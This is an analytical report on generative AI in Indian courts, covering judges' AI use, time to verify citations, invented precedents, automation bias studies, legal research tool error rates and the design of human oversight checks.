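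DCAF's *Artificial intelligence and access to justice in fragile and conflict-affected situations* (2026) reports that 44 per cent were actively using ChatGPT, but UNESCO's survey question covered AI tools in general. The 9 per cent figure covers guidelines as well as training, so the share whose organisation had given any training may be lower. UNDP's *Asia Pacific risks widening justice gaps without action* reports that 73 per cent wanted mandatory regulation. Respondents answered about a year after ChatGPT's release, and use has surely grown since. The survey gives a reasonable picture of how far training lagged behind use in 2023, but it is a poor guide to Indian trial courts today.

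Manupatra's survey is Indian and more recent, but more than a third of its respondents were law students. In-house lawyers were the third-largest group, with 27 people, so at most 27 judicial officers took part. According to a press release carried by ThePrint, only 48.8 per cent of respondents insisted on reviewing AI output before use. It would be worrying if the rest used the output unread, but some of them may have chosen a milder answer about checking. People's answers about trust also don't show whether they look up the law report at the end of a working day.

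*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* found that law students seem to verify AI output partly because they have encountered a hallucination before. The Vijayawada judge likewise promised to verify citations only after a tool had misled her. To teach the habit earlier, the paper proposes laboratory sessions in which law students look for hallucinations and check summaries against the latest judgments. Judicial academies could use the same exercise so that judges first encounter a fake precedent in training rather than after citing one in an order.

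The American survey is the best model for India. The researchers drew 502 names at random from four kinds of federal judge and collected replies from 2 to 19 December 2025, according to Northwestern University's *Federal judges report broad adoption of AI tools* (2026). Only 22.3 per cent replied, which leaves a margin of error of about nine percentage points even if the respondents were typical. Still, every judge on the list had a chance of being selected, which isn't true of an open online questionnaire. The e-Committee could draw a similar sample of trial judges, but it should probably let someone else collect the answers, because a judge won't readily admit to using ChatGPT on a form that her High Court might read.

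### Where "14 to 17 minutes per case" comes from

Some lawyers think the shortage of skill is a distraction, because even a trained judge wouldn't have time to check. Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents* says a district judge has 14 to 17 minutes per case, so it is "operationally implausible" to expect her to look up every citation lawyers put before her. It bases the figure on a study of more than 1,700 Indian district courts, published in the Cambridge journal *Data and Policy*, but that study didn't measure time in minutes.

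The researchers calculated how many days each of 1,775 courts needed to decide half of its cases from 2010 to 2018. The overall median was 190 days. They also divided each court's total cases by its average number of judges, which gave a median workload of 4,270 cases per judge. They call this an annual figure, but their printed formula has no term for years.

If the figure is annual, dividing 4,270 cases by 250 to 300 working days gives 14 to 17 cases per day. Law and Other Things seems to have turned these into minutes. For a judge who sits for four hours a day, the numbers happen to be similar, since 240 minutes divided among 17 cases is about 14 minutes each. But a case usually comes back several times a year, so the true time per hearing is probably shorter. The argument about time may therefore be right, even though its best-known number apparently comes from a mistake.

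Law and Other Things also cites the study as evidence that district courts have very few judges whatever their productivity. In fact, the researchers found that the 15 fastest courts and the 15 slowest had similar numbers of judges, but the fast courts had far more cases per judge. They suggest that pressure may make courts work faster and that appointing more judges may not help.

That conclusion seems too strong. In 2018, half of all criminal cases ended within two days in the fast courts and within 541 days in the slow ones. A court can have a very large docket and still be fast if it mostly hears minor offences that end in a quick fine. The study also excluded the quality of decisions and had no data on the time judges spend preparing outside court, so it does not show whether a judge who finished a case in two days checked the citations, or whether there were any to check.

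### What a course can't change

Nearly 55 million cases were pending in the district courts and High Courts in December 2025, according to ThePrint. Pandit and Zaffar report that a government paper estimated in 2018 that clearing the backlog would take 324 years at the rate of the time. The estimate presumably reflects how slowly the total was falling, not how long judges would need to decide that many cases. District courts alone received 2.25 million new cases in May 2026, or about 27 million a year at that pace, so they must be deciding a similar number or the backlog would be growing much faster. For a judge with a citation to check, these new cases are a more immediate problem than the backlog.

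Empty posts make the lists longer, because another judge has to take over the cases. In January 2024 the High Courts had 783 judges, about 70 per cent of their approved number. Carnegie Endowment (2021) notes that India has very few judges for its population. It adds that filling vacancies won't be enough if judges' productivity differs widely, and that evidence on productivity is sparse. Rao (2021) used records of six million trials to follow district courts as their share of filled posts rose or fell. Comparing each court with itself over time is a better way to find the effect of an extra judge than comparing the fastest courts with the slowest.

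Judges also move between courts, and in the *Data and Policy* study their average term in one court was 1.4 years. According to ThePrint, DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab warn that the use of AI in courts depends on individuals and is vulnerable to their transfer or retirement. A judge who transfers keeps her own skills, but the stenographer she taught to check transcripts against the audio may then work for a judge who sees no need for the check.

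Limited access to legal databases also makes checking harder. Indian Kanoon offers many High Court rulings for free, but SCC Online and Manupatra are commercial services, and there seems to be no published count of how many trial judges have a subscription. A judge without one will have trouble verifying an old High Court ruling that appears in only one law report, because failing to find it in a free database is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

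Much of the work is still on paper, too. Lawyers filed only 13 per cent of new district court cases electronically in May 2026, by the e-Committee's count:

| District courts under | New cases, May 2026 | Filed electronically |
|---|---|---|
| Kerala High Court | 65,260 | 95% |
| Delhi High Court | 103,084 | 47% |
| Allahabad High Court (Uttar Pradesh) | 853,910 | 0.3% |
| Andhra Pradesh High Court | 18,763 | None |
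| All High Courts | 2,252,744 | 13% |

Some states' totals look too low to be complete, so the percentages are rough. The e-Committee doesn't report how often the internet fails in courtrooms, which would matter just as much. During an outage, even a judge who has learned to look up cases online has to postpone the order or accept the citation unchecked.

Language causes different problems in legal research and in translation. Most precedents are in English, so a judge who hears cases in Hindi or Tamil has to read a long judgment in her second working language to see whether it supports a point. Translation lacks people who know both languages well enough, and training on automation bias won't supply translators for languages such as Santali. The Blavatnik School of Government quotes Justice Gautam Patel of the Bombay High Court, who said in September 2025 that an accused person may know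 neither English nor Hindi, and that nobody had updated the system for providing documents in other languages for seven or eight years.

### One day's citations

Checking time depends on how many citations a judge relies on, which nobody has counted. A rough calculation can still show which assumptions matter.

If each of a judge's 4,270 cases comes up three times a year, she hears about 50 cases a day over 250 working days. With five hours in court, she has six minutes per case. Most of these hearings end in an adjournment or a routine direction. If eight a day end in orders that each cite four precedents, she has 32 citations to verify. The advocate Manu Abhishek Bhardwaj estimated that cross-checking citations takes under ten minutes. The calculation here assumes ten minutes for each citation, with five to find the judgment and five to read the relevant part.

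A free lookup tool could search public databases for every citation in a draft order and list the ones it can't find. The user would spend an assumed 15 seconds on each citation. A better version would also open each judgment at the cited paragraph, which might cut the reading time to two minutes.

| How she checks | Time per citation | Time for 32 citations |
|---|---|---|
| Finds and reads each case by hand | 10 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |
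| Tool finds the case, she reads it | 5 minutes 15 seconds | 2 hours 48 minutes |
| Tool opens the cited paragraph, she reads it | 2 minutes 15 seconds | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| Tool confirms that the case exists, she reads nothing | 15 seconds | 8 minutes |

Checking everything by hand would take longer than the court sits each day, and the Chief Justice complained that checking citations adds to the courts' work. But the total time depends heavily on how many orders contain citations. A judge who writes two such orders a day would need 80 minutes to check them by hand, and less if she cites rulings on bail or injunctions that she has already read and used for years. A shared list of precedents that the court's judges had verified would save more time.

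The eight-minute check offers the most benefit for the time it takes, since it would have flagged all four citations in Vijayawada and four of the six in the Essel case. It would also flag some real cases. If the tool failed to find one real case in twenty, the judge would have to look up one or two by hand each day, adding 10 to 20 minutes. The check wouldn't catch a real case with an invented quotation, such as the other two in the Essel order. To catch those, the tool would have to search the cited judgment for the quoted words, which a computer can do quickly without generative AI.

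Law and Other Things proposes making such a tool a compulsory part of the e-filing system. It would check every case and quoted passage in a lawyer's submission and show the judge any discrepancy before the hearing, without rejecting the filing. This is a good proposal for Kerala, but the tool would miss almost all district court cases in Uttar Pradesh, where lawyers file them on paper. It would also have missed the invented precedents in Vijayawada and the Essel case, because they didn't come from lawyers' filings. The tool should therefore also check the judge's draft order just before she signs it.

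LegRAA is still a pilot, so it won't fill the gap soon. Another official program, Digital Courts 2.1, helps judges dictate orders and judgments, according to *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests*. Faster dictation may save a judge an hour a day, but it also lets her finish more orders, each with citations to check.

### Is the main gap skill or time?

The strongest evidence of a skill gap concerns precedents invented by AI. To avoid her mistake, the Vijayawada judge needed only about forty minutes and the knowledge that chatbots can invent precedents. More staff might have lightened her workload, but she would still have believed the tool. Training is quicker and cheaper than appointing judges. Judges answer for the accuracy of their orders, so it is only fair to tell them beforehand what can go wrong.

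The evidence that lack of time limits checking is stronger for transcripts and translations, where no lookup tool exists. A judge may know that the software drops negatives and still have no time to replay the testimony, and the same is true of a vetter with a hundred pages to compare. Teaching them more about AI errors would worry them more but would not make them much more accurate unless they also had fewer pages or more colleagues.

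Courts should start with an hour's lesson and a lookup tool to reduce fake precedents, and with hiring stenographers to check transcripts if they want better depositions. The hiring need not be very expensive. If a court records three hours of testimony a day and a stenographer replays ten minutes of each hour, the check takes 30 minutes, so one stenographer could cover ten courtrooms in a five-hour day. The 4,000 courts that use Adalat AI would need about 400 stenographers, plus time to correct the errors they find. The stenographers would miss most isolated errors because they would hear only a sixth of the testimony, but the High Courts would learn how often the software mistranscribes witnesses.

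## Experiments on whether judges catch automated errors

Lookup tools, extra stenographers and lessons on AI are worth paying for only if they help people catch more mistakes. No published experiment appears to have tested whether they help Indian judges do so.

The closest Indian research is about speed. J-PAL's *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial State Capacity*, a project page from a network of economists who run randomised trials, describes a pilot of Adalat AI in the eastern state of Odisha. Researchers randomly assigned 80 courtrooms to work with or without the software, and they plan a larger, statewide trial. They will count decided cases, adjournments and judgments, and use AI to rate the judgments' structure, clarity and legal reasoning. A Stanford Law School talk notice says Adalat AI raised judges' productivity two- to threefold in randomised trials, but there seems to be no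 published study behind the figure.

These measures would not reveal a wrong word in a deposition. If the software turns "did not see" into "saw", a judge can write a clear and well-reasoned judgment that relies on testimony the witness never gave. The researchers could check for such errors fairly cheaply by recording an hour of testimony in every courtroom, whether or not it uses the software, and comparing each recording with the signed record.

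For now, the evidence comes from other countries, and often from people who aren't judges.

### A trial with 1,559 judges in Pakistan

Pakistan's trial courts resemble India's more closely than any others in this research, with the same colonial roots, long lists of cases and few support staff. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report on JudgeGPT, a chatbot they built for these courts using OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and adds footnotes that link to the passages it used. The researchers randomly divided 1,559 volunteers, about half of the country's trial judges, into three groups.

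| What the judges got | Judges | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and a course on using it | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| The general course only | 182 | Comparison group | Comparison group |

The course on JudgeGPT consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures with homework. It warned about invented citations and had judges practise checking answers against sources. Judges who took it used the chatbot more for improving text and summarising, and less for open questions of law. This is a benefit of the training, because chatbots are more likely to invent answers to such questions, including fake precedents. Still, about a fifth of all prompts were for substantive work, such as assessing the right decision or writing reasons without much input from the judge.

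Districts with more trained judges also decided more cases. In districts with the median share of trained judges, one fifth, the increase was 6.3 per cent. If the trained judges accounted for all of it, each must have decided nearly a third more cases, which is a large increase to attribute to a chatbot they opened once or twice a week.

Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) quotes Mehmood as saying that the researchers found no corresponding decrease in the quality of decisions. They measured quality partly by the number of appeals per thousand decided cases, which fell slightly. They also had a GPT model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the course. The model chose the later opinion about 59 per cent of the time for judges who took the JudgeGPT course, against 42 per cent in the comparison group. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed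 with the model's choices about as often as they agreed with each other.

Neither measure counts AI errors that a judge accepted. The Vijayawada order cited four invented precedents but gave conventional reasons, so it might well have scored highly for clarity and reasoning. Appeals are also a weak signal, because not every losing party can afford one. It may take years to learn how many of the Pakistani decisions are reversed. If JudgeGPT recorded which footnotes judges opened, a count of those would be a better measure of verification than the number of logins.

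### Law students, teachers and a Polish exam jury

No published experiment appears to have given judges AI-written legal text with planted errors. The closest legal study, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), concerns debt claims in Los Angeles that the debtor never answered. Before the court rules for the lender, its staff check more than a dozen legal requirements in about four minutes per case.

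Worledge and colleagues gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and twelve real case files each. A randomly chosen group also saw AI recommendations with quotations from the file. These students averaged 5.3 percentage points higher accuracy per requirement and took about a quarter less time. They corrected most of the AI's wrong recommendations, but accepted some wrong ones on points that students without AI got right.

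The gain in accuracy did not mean that they found more of every kind of defect:

| Defect in the lender's papers | Defective files reviewed | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, or claim too old | 32 | 91% | 97% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 68% | 63% |
| Request larger than the original claim | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| Balance owed | 14 | 79% | 86% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 50% | 50% |

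Most of these differences are only one or two files, so the gain is sizeable only in the third row. The students also worked under better conditions than the court's own staff, with up to ten minutes per case and a checklist.

Planted errors give a cleaner test because the researchers know where every mistake is. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested education experts this way. According to PsyPost, the experts were working teachers in Greece. They reviewed identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, which was labelled as either a person's or an AI's. When the score was too harsh, the teachers' revised marks were 22 per cent further from the correct mark if the score was labelled as an AI's rather than a person's. The label made no clear difference when the score was too lenient.

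Nobody has run this experiment with judges, and results about students' marks may not apply to depositions. But a Polish case suggests that good prose can mislead legal experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes how language models attempted the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. They wrote judgments that cited non-existent statutes or applied real provisions to irrelevant points. The judgments were so well written that they at first seemed legally valid even to the exam jury. This observation comes from a single jury, and the errors it missed were not counted.

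### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, can lead a judge to sign a transcript with a wrong verb or a registry official to pass a defective petition because the software did not flag it.

One of the clearer measurements of automation bias comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making Under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then showed them an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but 7 per cent of the time, wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure made these errors more severe but not more frequent.

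Those experts had their own answer before they saw the AI's. A judge reading a transcript usually has no written answer of her own to defend, and neither does a clerk who starts from an AI's list of precedents. In laboratory simulations of criminal judging, wrong advice misled people more when they saw it before making up their minds. That is a good reason for a law clerk to run her own search before looking at the AI's list.

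*Human AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* reports that participants overrode an algorithm when the evidence contradicted it, but tended to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. Judges may likewise find a transcription error especially hard to spot if it matches what they expected the witness to say.

Rare errors are harder to spot because most of a reviewer's doubts turn out to be false alarms. Suppose a stenographer notices 90 per cent of the wrong lines in a transcript and mistakenly doubts 2 per cent of the correct ones. If 100 lines in 1,000 are wrong, she will doubt about 108 lines and be right about 90 of them. If only five are wrong, she will doubt about 24 and be right about four or five. After playing back the audio twenty times without finding an error, she will sensibly start to trust the software and miss some of the five.

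Users of a tool that seldom fails get few reminders to check it. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, law students who had encountered invented citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never encountered one. The difference may instead arise because careful students find more fakes.

### Judges who overruled risk scores

The best field evidence on judges and algorithms concerns the risk scores that some American courts use. It seems to contradict these findings, because the judges often ignored the scores.

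In Dane County, Wisconsin, a tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses a person's age and criminal history to recommend either cash bail or release on a signature. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 hearings in which chance determined whether the judge saw the recommendation. Judges departed from it 30 per cent of the time when they had not seen it and 24.5 per cent of the time when they had. Judges who had seen it rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail, but only one in nine of those for release.

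Seeing the score did not reduce the judges' rate of wrong decisions, such as demanding cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Following the score in every case would have been worse, since it recommended cash bail for too many people who posed no problem. Researchers can't observe how a person who got cash bail would have behaved if released on a signature. But because chance determined who saw the score, they could estimate the difference in error rates with and without it.

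Virginia used a risk score to identify nonviolent offenders whom the state wanted to keep out of prison, but judges there also often departed from the recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative to prison received one. The scores still influenced judges, as offenders just inside the low-risk cut-off were six percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just outside it. But there was no robust fall in reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. They were systematically lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk.

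That leniency reflected a view about blame rather than a correction of the tool's errors. Young people do reoffend more often, and the judges probably knew it, but Virginia's courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. In the final version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) simulate what would have happened if judges had strictly followed the score. Fewer people would have gone to prison, but young defendants would have received longer sentences.

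A high rate of overruling can indicate poor checking. If 200 of 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations are wrong, a judge who overrules 300 at random will correct about 60 errors and introduce about 240 new ones, leaving about 380 wrong decisions. A judge who overrules only 100 recommendations, all of them wrong, leaves 100 wrong decisions.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of this research, describes work by Angelova and colleagues on 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm. The better judges made good use of information that the algorithm lacked, and were less likely to release people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges also used such information, but poorly. They tended to jail people who lived out of state, although an address predicted little.

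Judges can also introduce errors when they overrule a machine. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Sympathy for the defendant, which was legally irrelevant, swayed the judges but not the model. A judge with the final say who overruled GPT-4o out of sympathy would have got the law wrong.

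Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence doesn't suggest judges rely too much on automated advice. That is fair for risk scores, but the conclusion shouldn't be extended to the tools in Indian courts, where the draft regulations would ban risk scores. A bail judge reads the file, forms a view of the defendant and then compares it with the score, and she may already have strong opinions about whether a nineteen-year-old belongs in prison. A judge reading a machine transcript has no other file to form a view from, so she has no opinion of her own about whether a shopkeeper said *kandu* ("saw") or *kandilla* ("didn't see").

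Translations and research notes work in a similar way, because they supply the material the judge uses to form her view. Unlike scores, they at least have a source to check against.

### Error rates of legal research tools

How much checking a research tool needs depends partly on how often it is wrong, and no single error rate applies to all tools. The 2024 Stanford figures in the Supreme Court's white paper are now out of date, but newer products still make mistakes. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) describes an April 2026 ruling in which a US appeal court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a current Westlaw tool.

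Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared four products with lawyers on 200 American research questions. According to Xira, the products answered accurately 79 to 81 per cent of the time and the lawyers 71 per cent. The test did not include the market leaders, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes. The lawyers' score matters as much as the products' to a court deciding whether to buy a tool, because a check by someone who is wrong more often than the software may not help much.

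| Test | What counted as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2024 | A false or unsupported answer | 17% to 33% for commercial research tools |
| Vals AI, October 2025 | A research answer with anything substantively wrong | 19% to 21% for the products, 29% for lawyers |
| *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, early 2026 | A wrong answer on Indian contract law, given with confidence of 9 or 10 out of 10 | 6.7% for ChatGPT, 15% for Perplexity, 31.7% for Meta AI |
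| Demir, October 2026 | Choosing a legal holding when none of those offered was right | 38% to 86% for generative models |

The Indian test used 60 invented disputes based on real cases. All three chatbots did worst on disputes about a 2018 amendment that made it easier to force someone to perform a contract. ChatGPT was right on 70 per cent of those, Perplexity on 60 per cent and Meta AI on 50 per cent. Meta AI's self-reported confidence averaged 9.1 out of 10, so a judge could not have used it to decide which answers to check.

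The last row comes from *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), which gave models passages from American judgments and asked them to pick the holding for which the court had cited a case. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the right answer with "none of these". Even the most cautious generative model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose a wrong holding in 37.8 per cent of them. The models were mostly small and cheap, and the items were hard by design, so this isn't the error rate of everyday research. But the test resembles the position of a judge who asks for authority on a point that no court has decided.

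Demir also reports that a public tracker lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. Checking that the authority exists would not have exposed those citations.

### A better tool can leave more errors

The number of errors that reach the record depends on the tool and the checker together:

errors left = outputs × error rate × (1 − share caught)

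Suppose a court compares two research tools. All the inputs here are assumptions, chosen to show how the formula works.

| | Poor tool, checked closely | Better tool, checked loosely |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 20% | 5% |
| Errors produced | 200 | 50 |
| Share caught | 90% | 40% |
| Errors left | 20 | 30 |

The better tool makes a quarter as many errors as the poor one, but 50 per cent more errors go uncaught. Its users would have to catch 60 per cent of its errors to let through only as many as with the poor tool. If the better tool also let the court produce 1,500 research notes in the same time, 45 errors would get through.

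The share caught can fall even if nobody becomes less careful. For example, 150 of the poor tool's 200 errors might be invented cases and 50 might be false summaries of real ones. A clerk who looks up every case but reads quickly might catch all 150 invented cases but only ten of the false summaries, leaving 40 errors. If the supplier then stopped the tool from inventing cases, only the 50 false summaries would remain, and the same clerk would again miss 40. The supplier could truthfully advertise a 75 per cent reduction in errors, although the court's orders would be no more accurate than before.

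The formula leaves out correct outputs that a checker wrongly changes, which mattered a great deal with the bail scores. It also gives all errors equal weight, unless a court counts only those that change the meaning or the result. The share of errors that checkers catch is still a guess, because no Indian court has measured it.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies and argued that they do harm. They assume that people can tell good algorithmic advice from bad, but the evidence suggests that people often can't. Green argued that requiring oversight therefore gives false reassurance and lets agencies adopt tools that would look too flawed to use on their own. When something goes wrong, the person who was supposed to catch the error is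 blamed instead of the officials who chose the tool.

In an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people predicted crime better with an algorithm's advice than without it, but worse than the algorithm alone. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 7,651 participants judged the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Giving a human the final say over an algorithm's recommendation removed at least part of the unfairness that participants saw in machine decisions, although they had no evidence that this human caught any mistakes. The Supreme Court's call in the Essel case for a human in the loop "at every stage" could reassure the public in the same way.

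Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show by experiment that people can oversee it as planned, and submit the justification and the evidence to public review before adopting the algorithm.

Courts without AI also make plenty of errors. Worledge and colleagues checked 92 requests for default judgment in Los Angeles and found serious defects in six, none of which the court had rejected. Imperfect human review of an imperfect AI tool could still improve on that. This doesn't justify a rule that merely orders people to be careful, but such review should be compared with the court's present work rather than with perfection.

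The other reply is that the way a court designs a check affects how many errors the checker catches, though the evidence for this varies with the method.

Source links have the most support. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which free-form explanations made people trust wrong AI advice more, while explanations that let them verify the answer could reduce this. In their own trial, students made 62 per cent fewer mistakes about the balance owed when the AI showed them the relevant quotations. But the comparison group had no AI, so the trial can't separate the effect of the quotations from that of the recommendations. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) come closer to doing so in *Building a Better Lawyer*, which tested 206 law students on legal complaints. AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality, but AI highlighting of the original text cut the time taken by 30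 per cent with no measured loss of quality. Highlighting keeps readers looking at the source, where they can check for errors.

Omissions are a harder problem because a link can't point to something the software left out. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) addresses them by showing reviewers facts that a summary omitted, as well as claims that the deposition doesn't support. This could help a judge with a long record, if the deposition itself is accurate.

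No comparable experiment has tested sampling, but the statistics are straightforward. If one output in a hundred is wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one error. Someone who examines the sample carefully can estimate how many errors remain after the ordinary check. A High Court would then learn, before a losing party reported it, that a tool or a tired group of checkers was failing.

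A second reader helps if they check the document from scratch. If two people each catch 60 per cent of errors independently, together they will miss 16 per cent, rather than the 40 per cent that one would miss alone. Several people read the Essel order, but they missed every error because each relied on the reader before. In the Los Angeles study, trained law students who reviewed the same files separately disagreed on 12 per cent of the entries about payment dates and limitation, so the researchers collected three opinions and took the majority. The students' disagreements also showed the researchers where to look again. A second reader who has already seen the first reader's answer is much less useful for this.

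In some cases, a machine can check another machine's answers. Demir accepted a generative model's answer only when a separate model, built to return probabilities instead of text, chose the same holding. This halved the wrong citations and sent the disputed items to a person. General-purpose checkers do less well. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, and GPT-5 found 84.4 per cent of them. But its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was only 55 per cent, which implies that roughly three in five of its warnings were wrong, and a judge who received such warnings every day would soon stop reading them.

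Green is right that a court should have this evidence before it relies on a human check, and the replies suggest what to test. A judicial academy could give 200 judges the same ten-page transcript, with five planted errors that change what the witness said. Half of the judges, chosen at random, would get a version that plays the recording when they click on a line. All of them would have their usual time for a deposition, and they would work on training copies so that no false line could enter a real case. If the judges with the recording caught no more errors than the others, the High Court would know that linking the transcript to the recording was not enough, and that it had to give judges time to listen or pay someone else to listen.
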